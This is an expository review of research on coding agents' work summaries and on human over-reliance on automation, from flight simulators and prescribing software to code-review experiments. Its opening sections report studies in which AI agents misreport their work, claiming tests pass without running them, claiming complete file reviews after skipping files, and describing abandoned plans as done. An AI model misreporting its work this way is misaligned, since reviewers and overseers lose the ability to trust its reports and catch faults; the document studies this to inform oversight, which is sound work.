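An agent's summary has the same weakness as an edited test, because the agent describes its own work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared summaries with execution traces in 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' work with coding agents. A typical session contained 59 actions, and its final summary made four claims. On average, the summaries referred to 9.4% of the actions. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the summary alone scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

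A summary is supposed to be short, so leaving out many actions is not a fault in itself. The bigger concern is that reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a sparse summary that she should open the trace.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports describe what the agent did or what it had said it would do. They reduced the plan, the trace and the report to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how much of the report's sequence appears, in order, in each of the other two:

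*repair = (share of the report found in the plan) − (share of the report found in the trace)*

If the refund agent planned to read the code, edit it and run the tests, but skipped the tests and reported all three steps, its repair score would be one-third, because the plan would contain all of the reported steps and the trace only two-thirds of them. The median score was zero, so reports did not generally match the plan better than the trace. But scores tended to be higher when the plan and trace differed more (rank correlation 0.55).

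Part of that correlation follows from the definitions. The score can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan, because a trace that contains every planned step in order must contain at least as much of the report as the plan does. The finding is consistent with agents reporting abandoned plans as completed work, but the size of the correlation overstates the evidence for that.

The study gives examples of individual claims but no usable rate for how many were true. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge such claims and checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 67% of the claims in that sample, while the human coder accepted 36%, so they rightly drew no conclusion from the model's figures. The human figure is not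 a rate for all claims either, because the sample was stratified by verdict.

### How often the reports are wrong

The best available estimate of how often coding agents' reports are unfaithful relies on human judgment. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) took 435 reports from randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions. One researcher compared each report with the record of the work before it, and another verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or could not fully support it, and found at least one such claim in 162 reports, or 37%.

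They classified a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what it had achieved, often after doing real work and passing real tests. One agent had to make sure that a database's tables kept their indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete". But the code skipped this step for tables that already had a certain kind of key, a case the tests did not cover. The fault has the same form as the one in partial refunds, and the reviewer would have seen a green check beside a confident summary. Users noticed all the errors in this set, so it probably contains few of the subtler ones.

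Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) report a far lower figure in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They compared the descriptions of 23,247 agent-written pull requests with the code and found a serious mismatch in 1.7%, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. They also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common problem, found in 45% of them, was that the description included changes the agent had not made.

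The two rates measure different things because Yang and colleagues checked each claim against the record, while Gong and colleagues used a formula. The formula scores whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the agent edited the kinds of file the description mentions, and whether the wording fits the type of task. It can catch an agent that claims to have added tests and edited no test file, but it would pass the refund description, since the agent did edit the refund code. In a hand-checked sample, it found only 55% of the serious mismatches. The 1.7% is best read as the rate of crude mismatches, which a reviewer could catch by glancing at the list of files.

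Agents also write summaries of reviews, and a reviewer may rely on one instead of reading the files herself. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files containing planted defects and to state what their reviews had covered. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the model. Even by that generous standard, the agents left files unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 409 of those runs they claimed a complete review anyway, and in another 213 they did not mention the gap.

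The agents read every file in 366 runs and made 409 false claims of a complete review. Even if they accurately reported a complete review in all 366 runs, 53% of such claims would have been false. Agents that made false claims missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. The rate of false claims could be quite different outside these five scenarios, but the models were recent and ran in their makers' own tools or, for the open models, in Claude Code, and nothing in the instructions encouraged them to cheat.

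An agent's admission of failure seems more dependable than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compares final reports with the record. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but the difference is useful to a reviewer. If an agent writes "All tests pass" whenever the check is green, the statement adds nothing to the check, and 11.6% of the passing changes in the invented example would still be faulty. If the agent wrote "I did not limit partial refunds", the reviewer would learn something that she could not learn from any test in the project.

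## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automation

Researchers rarely know how many code changes with a green check are faulty. In laboratory studies of automation, psychologists decide in advance when the automation will fail. They can then count the failures that people miss, compare them with the errors of people working unaided, and in some experiments log what each person looked at before deciding. The tasks come from aviation, process control, medicine and factory inspection.

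### Steady automation and competing tasks

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented what they described as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people worked on a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while automation watched the gauges for malfunctions. The automation caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people, and a share that alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the automation missed.

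Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described what appears to be one of these experiments in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Twenty-four adults watched four gauges, on which 16 malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The automation usually detected a malfunction and corrected it within four seconds. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. One group used constant automation, which caught 14 malfunctions in every block for half of the group and 9 for the other half. The other group used variable automation, which switched between these two levels, so both groups had the same average number of failures to catch. The experimenters told everyone that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed, but also asked them to concentrate on the joystick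 and fuel tasks.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block. In each of the remaining eleven blocks, people with variable automation detected significantly more of the failures, and after the fourth block they detected over 80%. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with constant automation then improved, but still noticed fewer malfunctions than those who had worked with variable automation.

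Lack of capacity cannot easily explain the gap. Both groups had the same three tasks, and people with variable automation caught more malfunctions without doing worse on the joystick or fuel tasks. People with constant automation could apparently have caught more too, so their misses fit over-trust better than displacement. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected this result based on the work of the psychologist Langer, who argued that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view if the device keeps behaving the same way.

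How reliable the automation was seemed to matter less than whether its reliability stayed constant. People whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block and people whose automation missed two did not differ significantly in the share of those misses they caught. But with only six people at each level, the experiment may have been too small to detect a sizeable difference. CI probably resembles the constant automation, since it runs much the same tests on every change and misses the same kinds of fault.

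In the 1993 paper, people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This supports the view, which Parasuraman and Manzey later built into their attention model, that complacency arises only when people have competing tasks. It also suggests that a reviewer with no other work to do would notice most of what CI misses, although judging a recommendation is harder than watching a gauge, and people who receive wrong advice can make many errors even when they have nothing else to do.

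### When advice is missing or wrong

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 students that she also published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. The students steered a simulated aircraft and pressed buttons when it passed a point on a map or when a gauge entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail but that the map and the gauges were always right.

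The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while the unaided students missed 0.18 of them (3%). Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. They still missed its failures, so a low opinion of a signal evidently doesn't guarantee that people will check for themselves. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. A reviewer could similarly say in a survey that CI misses a lot and still rely on it to check permission rules.

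Medical students made similar errors without a joystick task to distract them. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each case contained one prescribing error, such as a harmful dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. The software flagged the error in three cases, missed it and flagged a safe medicine instead in another three, and gave no alerts in the rest. The students had access to a standard drug reference within the software and instructions to always double-check alerts against it.

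Without alerts, the students missed the error in 49% of cases. They missed it in 8% of cases with correct alerts and in 78% of cases with wrong ones. When the software flagged a safe medicine, they refused to prescribe it in 64% of cases, compared with 7% without alerts. Lyell and colleagues made some cases harder by listing eight medicines instead of three, and interrupted others with a dose calculation. Neither change significantly affected the students' errors.

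The students were still better off with alerts than without them, unless the alerts failed very often. If *f* is the share of cases in which the software overlooks the error, the share of errors that students miss is

*missed = 8.3% × (1 − f) + 77.8% × f*

This is lower than the unaided 49.1% as long as *f* is below about 59%. The calculation leaves out the safe medicines they refused and assumes they would rely on the alerts equally at every failure rate, which is unlikely when the rate is high. Skitka's aided students also did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the unaided. A team whose reviewers rely too much on CI would therefore probably make things worse by switching it off.

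Qualified doctors also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

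These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how often the radiologists would have erred on their own. Comparing people's answers before and after they see the advice comes closer to isolating its effect. Goddard and colleagues did this with general practitioners, who first said what they would prescribe and then saw the software's recommendation. According to Lyell and colleagues, wrong recommendations led a significant number of the practitioners to change correct answers to incorrect ones.

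Researchers have begun to find the same bias with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians who used one showed automation bias in their diagnoses. *Augmentation or erosion* raises the possibility that fluent, confident text makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, but found no study that tested this directly. It is therefore unclear whether an agent's confident summary misleads reviewers more than a green check alone.

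### What people open before they agree

Psychologists in Berlin used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system to find out whether people who make a wrong decision have looked at the evidence, since the decision alone does not show this. When something goes wrong, an automated aid sounds an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The tank levels, flow rates and graphs that would confirm or contradict the diagnosis stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each then appears for ten seconds. The computer therefore records everything the operator opens before ordering the repair.

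The researchers worked out in advance which readings an operator needs in order to verify each diagnosis, and scored operators by the share they opened:

*verification score = needed readings opened / needed readings*

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) introduced this measure in an experiment with 24 participants, according to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, 21% of the participants followed it, and they had generally not verified its diagnoses properly. The measure addresses part of Moray and Inagaki's objection to the label of complacency, because it defines a complete check. It doesn't show how often a complete check is worth the effort.

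In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, an experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 23 engineering students used an aid that diagnosed faults. While the aid was correct, the students opened an average of 60% of the relevant readings. At the end of the session it gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of them ordered the wrong repair. Students who caught the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. How much students checked while the aid was correct was therefore a good indication of whether they would catch its error. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-assisted hiring, similarly reports that the quality of people's decisions depended on how intensively they verified the system's output.

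Manzey and colleagues then ran a larger experiment, in which many people followed an aid's false diagnosis even though checking was nearly complete. They trained 56 engineering students for several hours and gave 42 of them an aid, while the other 14 diagnosed faults by hand. They explicitly warned the aided students to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly, and during these the students opened 93.5% of the strictly necessary readings. It misdiagnosed the next fault, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed that fault correctly.

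The students checked less thoroughly when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for faults they could verify with two readings, but 91.1% for the most complex faults, which also required operating part of the system and watching how it responded. The decline was steepest among students whose aid would carry out the whole repair once they confirmed the diagnosis. Most of them opened the readings but skipped the hands-on test. A code reviewer does much the same if she reads the diff for the refund change but never runs the program to try a partial refund.

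### Looking without detecting

In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, 18 students followed the false diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, about a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had done the same. These people had checked the diagnosis completely, as measured by the verification score.

Students who caught the false diagnosis slowed down when the readings contradicted it. Those who followed it spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had kept clicking through the readings out of routine, without taking in the numbers. They compared this to an earlier simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in which pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was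 wrong.

Reading times cannot rule out that the students noticed the contradiction and sided with the aid anyway. In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues therefore stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected a false diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to each other. The results suggested that wrong decisions had three sources. Some students had skipped necessary readings, some had opened them all but could not report what they had seen, and some could describe the contradiction but still followed the aid.

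A similar pattern appears in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing data. The interruptions came up only while a student was viewing drug information, so they provide a rough record of who opened it. In the interrupted cases with wrong alerts, 116 of 120 students triggered the interruption, yet 92 of the 116 missed the prescribing error and 69 refused the safe medicine. In the corresponding cases without alerts, only 84 students triggered the interruption, and 46 of them missed the error. These counts don't measure how closely anyone read, since a student may have opened the entry for the wrong medicine or only glanced at the right one. Still, students were more likely to open drug information with wrong alerts than with no alerts, and they were also more likely to miss the error.

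Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, compared looking and detecting more directly, using a task that resembles code review in that participants inspected work an automated system had apparently already inspected. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked components, scratches and bad soldering. The images were blurred except within a small square that followed the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of each board a student uncovered and for how long. Half of the students worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot had supposedly marked the defects. The marks were complete for the first 240 images but omitted 5 of the 24 defects in the last 80.

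Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board and took about the same time, starting at 19 seconds per image and speeding up to 11. Students in both groups agreed that they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the result. But those who worked alone found 4.23 of the five critical defects on average, missing 15%, while those who worked after the robot found 3.30, missing 34%.

Cymek and colleagues infer that the second group searched with less attention, but the evidence is only suggestive. Their reported p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .07, which misses the usual threshold of .05. They also tested for differences in search time and area only in the first three blocks, when the robot was still perfect. With 42 students, they could reliably detect only large differences between the groups, so they could have missed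 a modest difference in looking time. The students who worked alone had also spent three blocks finding defects themselves, so they may have become better at it than students who had seen each defect already marked.

Even with these doubts, the experiments together give good reason not to assume that someone who opened an artifact also examined it. In Manzey and colleagues' data, people who noticed the contradiction differed from those who missed it mainly in what they did after opening the readings. A reviewer might scroll through all four files of the refund change at her normal pace and mark each one as "Viewed" without noticing that the partial-refund branch has no limit.

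### Experience, warnings and a second observer

Professional experience reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. When the suggestion was wrong, Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced radiologists rated the image correctly more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that both experts and novices become complacent and that simple practice does not fix this.

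Experiencing a failure has a stronger effect. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the aid twice failed to sound the alarm during the main session. Among students who had never seen it fail before, 80% missed the first of these faults and 22% missed the second, which came three faults later. Manzey and colleagues likewise found in their second experiment that failures affected people more than a run of correct diagnoses did.

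However, people seem to apply the lesson only to the function that failed. Half of the students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment had experienced missed alarms in training. These students checked the system more often when no alarm was sounding, but they verified the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other half and followed its false diagnosis about as often. If code reviewers behave the same way, one who discovers that CI missed a fault may trust the green check less but accept the agent's summary as readily as before.

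General warnings had little effect in most of these experiments, since participants usually knew that the automation could fail. Skitka tested stronger warnings on 144 students working alone or in pairs. Neither telling them that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one significantly reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed.

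The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students who worked alone. In each pair, one student flew the aircraft and the other split their attention between helping to watch for events and doing arithmetic problems. Double checks between people can also fail when the first checker is reliable. Cymek and Manzey (2022) had people check the quality of chemical products after a colleague. When the colleague's work was almost free of errors, the second checkers checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who worked alone. Cymek and colleagues attribute this to social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one's own. A rule that requires two approvals could therefore add less protection than it appears to, especially if each reviewer knows that the other is careful.

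### From the laboratory to code review

The table gives the error rates for the experiments that included an unaided comparison.

| Task and failure | How often the aid failed | Errors without the aid | Errors when the aid failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulation: event not announced | 6 of 100 events | 3% | 41% |
| Prescribing: real error not flagged | 3 of 6 aided cases | 49% | 78% |
| Prescribing: safe medicine flagged | 3 of 6 aided cases | 7% | 64% |
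| Life-support system: wrong diagnosis | 1 of 19 faults | 7% | 43% |
| Circuit boards: defect not marked | 5 of 96 defects | 15% | 34% |

The error rates in the last column can't reliably predict how many faulty changes a code reviewer will approve, because the experimenters chose how often the aid failed and because the rates depend heavily on how hard each task is without help. The direction of the effect is more likely to hold in code review, since it appeared in students and professionals, with alarms and with recommendations, and in people who knew that the aid could be wrong.

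Checking also took much less time and effort in the laboratory than it usually does in code review. Skitka's students only had to look at another part of the screen, and Manzey and colleagues' students could expose most false diagnoses by opening two to four readings. Since the students mainly skipped the most laborious checks, reviewers could be expected to skip more than the students did. On the other hand, a reviewer puts her name to an approval and may have to explain it to colleagues later, whereas a student in an experiment faces few consequences for a mistake.

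Experts fixed the correct answers to the laboratory tasks in advance, but code review often has no such answers. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected some patches that their own projects had already merged. Even after careful reading, a reviewer who disagrees with an automated comment may be unsure whether the comment is right. Some decisions that look like automation bias may then be reasonable deference to a usually correct source.

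Most sessions lasted between one and a few hours, so they could not capture slower changes in how people work. Bahner and colleagues' students could improve quickly after the first missed alarm, probably because the system soon reached a critical state. A reviewer who approves a silent defect may not get such prompt feedback, so she has less opportunity to learn from it. Short experiments are also weak evidence about the loss of skill. When Manzey and colleagues took the aid away after two hours, the students diagnosed faults faster than before they had used it. That result does not support the idea that reliance makes reviewers slower, but two hours is hardly long enough to lose a skill.

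The experiments are least informative about reviewers who have too much to read. Skitka's unaided students noticed 97% of the critical events, and all but one of Manzey and colleagues' unaided students found the fault that the aid got wrong, so the workload in both experiments was light enough for adequate checking. The aided groups' errors are therefore evidence of over-trust or inattention without the overload that Romanchuk and Bondar consider decisive. To test displacement, an experimenter would have to keep the aid's accuracy constant and add work until nobody could check everything. Parasuraman and colleagues' comparison of one task with three comes closest, but even with three tasks, people with variable automation caught most of the failures.

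One older result suggests that the time a workflow allows can affect checking. Lorenz and colleagues (2002), whose work Manzey and colleagues discuss, tested an aid that carried out repairs automatically unless the operator vetoed them within a fixed interval. People who used it spent longer checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only recommended repairs. Manzey and colleagues caution that time pressure differed between the groups and that practice had a strong effect. When Manzey and colleagues tested a similar aid that waited for the operator's confirmation, people spent less time checking than those whose aid gave only a diagnosis. The fixed interval may have encouraged checking because operators could not finish sooner by agreeing quickly, whereas a code reviewer who approves quickly can move on to the next pull request.

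## Experiments with people reviewing code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied silent defects in the laboratory. They gave 36 people code from an agent to review. Some of the code was faulty but passed every automated check. The participants missed most of these faults, even though they had no queue of other changes to review.

The researchers had first interviewed 12 students and professionals who regularly used generative AI. The interviewees said they checked its work less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when it had been right several times in a row. Checking less in a hurry suggests displacement, while checking less after a run of correct answers suggests over-trust. Some had skipped checks deliberately, while others noticed only afterwards. One noticed when the AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me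 out of it". Another said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the user only typed replies such as "this did not work, fix this". Interviews miss the lapses that people never discovered, so it is useful to plant faults and count how many of them reviewers find.

### Silent defects behind a passing check

The participants were 19 to 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks, such as merging class times or totalling members' charges. The researchers controlled the agent's first attempt, which was correct in two tasks, failed the automated checks in two, and contained a silent defect in two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Their code had to pass the checks before they could move on, but they could not see what the checks tested. The researchers warned them in the instructions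 that the checks tested only basic functions, so code could pass and still break a requirement or fail on an unusual input.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 1 in 12 on the hardest task to 9 in 12 on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which defects were used.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three dimensions of oversight. Perceived oversight is how confident and thorough people say they were, behavioural oversight is what they observably did to check the work, and effective oversight is whether they fixed the defect. Participants often did well on the first two but failed to fix the defect. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the solution met all requirements 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

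Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. However, people gave these ratings after each task, and finding a defect may itself make them feel thorough.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the code and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have exposed the missed defects. The task with the highest success rate also took the least time on average, 6.1 minutes, while the task with the lowest success rate took 8.7. Participants spent 62% of the task not typing when they fixed the defect,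 compared with 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish fixed defects from missed ones.

### Where the checking failed

In the billing task, the function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancellations. The agent's version ignored refunds too. If a member paid €40 and got €40 back, the total should be zero, but this code would return €40. A participant could run the supplied example or ask the agent to "check" its work without seeing anything wrong. Testing a cancelled charge was reasonable, but it would not reveal the fault because the code handled cancellations correctly. To find the fault, participants had to test a refund or read that part of the code carefully.

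Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the checking got in each of the 71 cases. Participants did more than run the required checks in 65 cases, examined a risk relevant to the task in 40, produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35, and recognised the defect in 30. The table sorts the cases by the stage at which they ended.

| How far the checking got | Cases | Defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
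| Required checks only | 6 | 0 |
| Generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 | 0 |
| Relevant checks that could not reveal this defect | 5 | 0 |
| Revealing evidence, but defect not recognised | 5 | 0 |
| Defect recognised, but not successfully fixed | 4 | 0 |
| Defect recognised through a relevant check and fixed | 26 | 26 |
| Defect fixed without a targeted check | 2 | 2 |

Only six of the 43 misses came from relying on the pass alone. In 28, participants checked further but in ways that could not expose the defect. In another five, they saw the evidence but misread it, like the students in Manzey and colleagues' spacecraft simulation who opened every necessary reading and still accepted a false diagnosis. The 28 misses involved a problem that the simulation mostly avoided. A person checking code has to work out which test would be informative, whereas the simulation's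 designers could list in advance which readings would verify each diagnosis.

The count of six understates how much participants relied on proxy signals. Asking the agent whether its code is correct and rerunning an example that the code already handles also produce proxy signals. One participant ran the test cases and the required checks, "and when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". The counts are also approximate, since they depend on how the researchers classified messages and test runs. Two researchers who classified the same sample agreed 75% of the time. Silent reading leaves little trace in the logs, so some of the six may have read the code without finding the fault.

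After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. They had fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback, and they fixed 18 of 35 after it. They were no more likely to go beyond the required checks, but they recognised the defect in 19 cases, up from 11. The feedback may have taught them to choose better tests, though they had also had more practice. The feedback also revealed that some tasks contained hidden faults, and one participant said it made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". Yet participants' average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

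### After a visible failure

When a silent defect came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people check more carefully for a short time, and that a single success may end this effect. They call the evidence suggestive, but it is weak because the second group had only six people and only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups. The difference remained statistically significant after an adjustment for task difficulty. However, the paper also gives an overall success rate of 40% for the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 fixes rather than 13. If the missing fix belongs to the second group, that group's success rate doubles to 2 of 11.

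Fading vigilance would not fully explain the result. If the effect of a failure wore off, people should return to their usual success rate. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in each round fixed 39% of those defects, far more than 1 in 11. A correct result might make people less careful than usual, or the low rate among these six people may be due to chance. The 39% is an imperfect baseline, because by the second round everyone had already seen the agent fail once.

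### Overload, skill and stakes

Participants worked on one task at a time and moved on when they were satisfied, yet they still missed silent defects. Overload therefore cannot be the only reason people accept such defects. The experiment did not measure how much harm overload would add, because every participant had to handle the same number of tasks.

Some of the misses may not have been over-trust either, because over-trust means the person could have inspected the code more closely. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the groups included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The participant who trusted the two passing results also said they understood the expected output but "not all of the implementation", so more time alone might not have helped them much. Romanchuk and Bondar would count this gap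 in understanding as a lack of capacity, since they require a reviewer to understand a change.

Others may have judged the checking wasn't worth the effort. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more on a serious one. In the earlier formula for when reading is worthwhile, the loss from a fault, *L*, was close to zero for participants because no member would ever receive a wrong bill. *L* is higher for a reviewer at the web shop.

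The experiment also can't show how many misses the passing check caused, because every silent defect came with a pass and no group received the same faulty code without one. Some participants would have missed the defects anyway. The visible failures can't serve as the comparison, because they involved cruder faults, such as a function that returned nothing, and came with a comment exposing the problem. If people handle those better, the reason could be the failed check, the comment or the obviousness of the fault.

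### Starting from someone else's comments

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) did include an unaided comparison, though for a different signal. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, ranging from misleading documentation to faulty logic, and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. In a third of the reviews, developers worked from scratch. In another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT, and in the rest from one that identified every planted issue. The researchers had written these complete reviews but presented them as automated.

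Developers who started from ChatGPT's review found a median of 50% of the planted issues, the same as those who reviewed the code from scratch. ChatGPT had already identified 42% on average, so the developers who received its review seem to have found few of the others themselves. They reported more issues in total than the unaided developers, but these were mostly minor.

ChatGPT's comments also influenced where developers looked. Developers commented on 484 different lines of code in the 24 unaided reviews, compared with 371 in the 24 that started from ChatGPT's comments. The number of lines per review did not clearly differ, so the comments in the ChatGPT-assisted reviews overlapped more. This could make a second reviewer less effective, because two colleagues who start from the same automated comments are more likely to search the same places, and both may overlook a branch that the comments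 don't mention.

Reviews took an average of 56 minutes with ChatGPT's comments and 42 without, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the developers do not appear to have been lazy. As in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people kept working but looked in the wrong places. Developers who received the complete review spent longer reading and writing comments, an average of 17 minutes against 12, but time spent on the code itself did not differ significantly between the groups. Romanchuk and Bondar predict that added signals will take time away from the code, but these developers had no fixed time budget, so they could read the comments and still give the code as much time as they would have without them.

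When the supplied review was complete, developers usually kept everything in it and so reported all the planted issues. They also kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. The researchers did not plant false comments, so neither figure measures how often developers would follow bad advice. The experiment gives evidence of omission errors but can't measure commission errors, such as deleting a working refund limit because an automated reviewer calls it redundant.

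Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before they see an automated review. Developers may not like that order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers tried one tool that presented an AI review upfront and another that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred the upfront review, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

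Comments from colleagues seem to have a more benign effect. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether an existing comment about one type of bug would distract reviewers from other types. Existing comments could help reviewers find bugs they would otherwise have overlooked, and did not change their chances of finding other types. This was despite 70% of the 85 developers being prone to availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. The effect may differ from that of ChatGPT's reviews because those listed about nine issues on average and may have looked complete, whereas a colleague's comment about one bug does not suggest that the search is finished. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

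The order in which reviewers see files also matters. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 practitioners and students reviewed the same change with its files in different orders. They were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. Some programmers advise reading a change's tests before its code, because the tests show which cases the author considered. In the refund case, this might help a reviewer notice that no test covers partial refunds. If Fregnan and colleagues' result applies here, though, she would give less attention to the code she reads afterwards.

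### Judging whether a test is right

Reading the tests helps only if reviewers can tell good ones from bad ones. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false, and tests use them to compare actual results with expected ones. Each participant saw up to ten short functions, each with a description and an assertion written by a language model. They had to assume that the function was correct and judge whether the assertion described its behaviour.

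Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly. The gap in accuracy between correct and incorrect assertions was largest for a function that lists the elements two lists have in common, without duplicates. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function should return a single 1, but the incorrect assertion had two 1s as the expected result. Only 10% of those who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% recognised the correct one as right.

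Kaufman and colleagues called an assertion incorrect if it rejected a result that met the requirements. A reviewer who approves one adds a test that may fail on sound code. A developer will probably notice the failure, so these errors are not the most dangerous kind for someone who relies on passing tests. An assertion that checks too little counted as correct, since it never rejects a good result. Participants also rated how completely each assertion described the function, and for correct assertions these ratings were only weakly related to how many bugs the assertion could detect (rank correlation 0.18). Participants were therefore poor at judging how many bugs an assertion could detect, which matters more than spotting incorrect assertions when a reviewer wants to know how far to trust a passing test.

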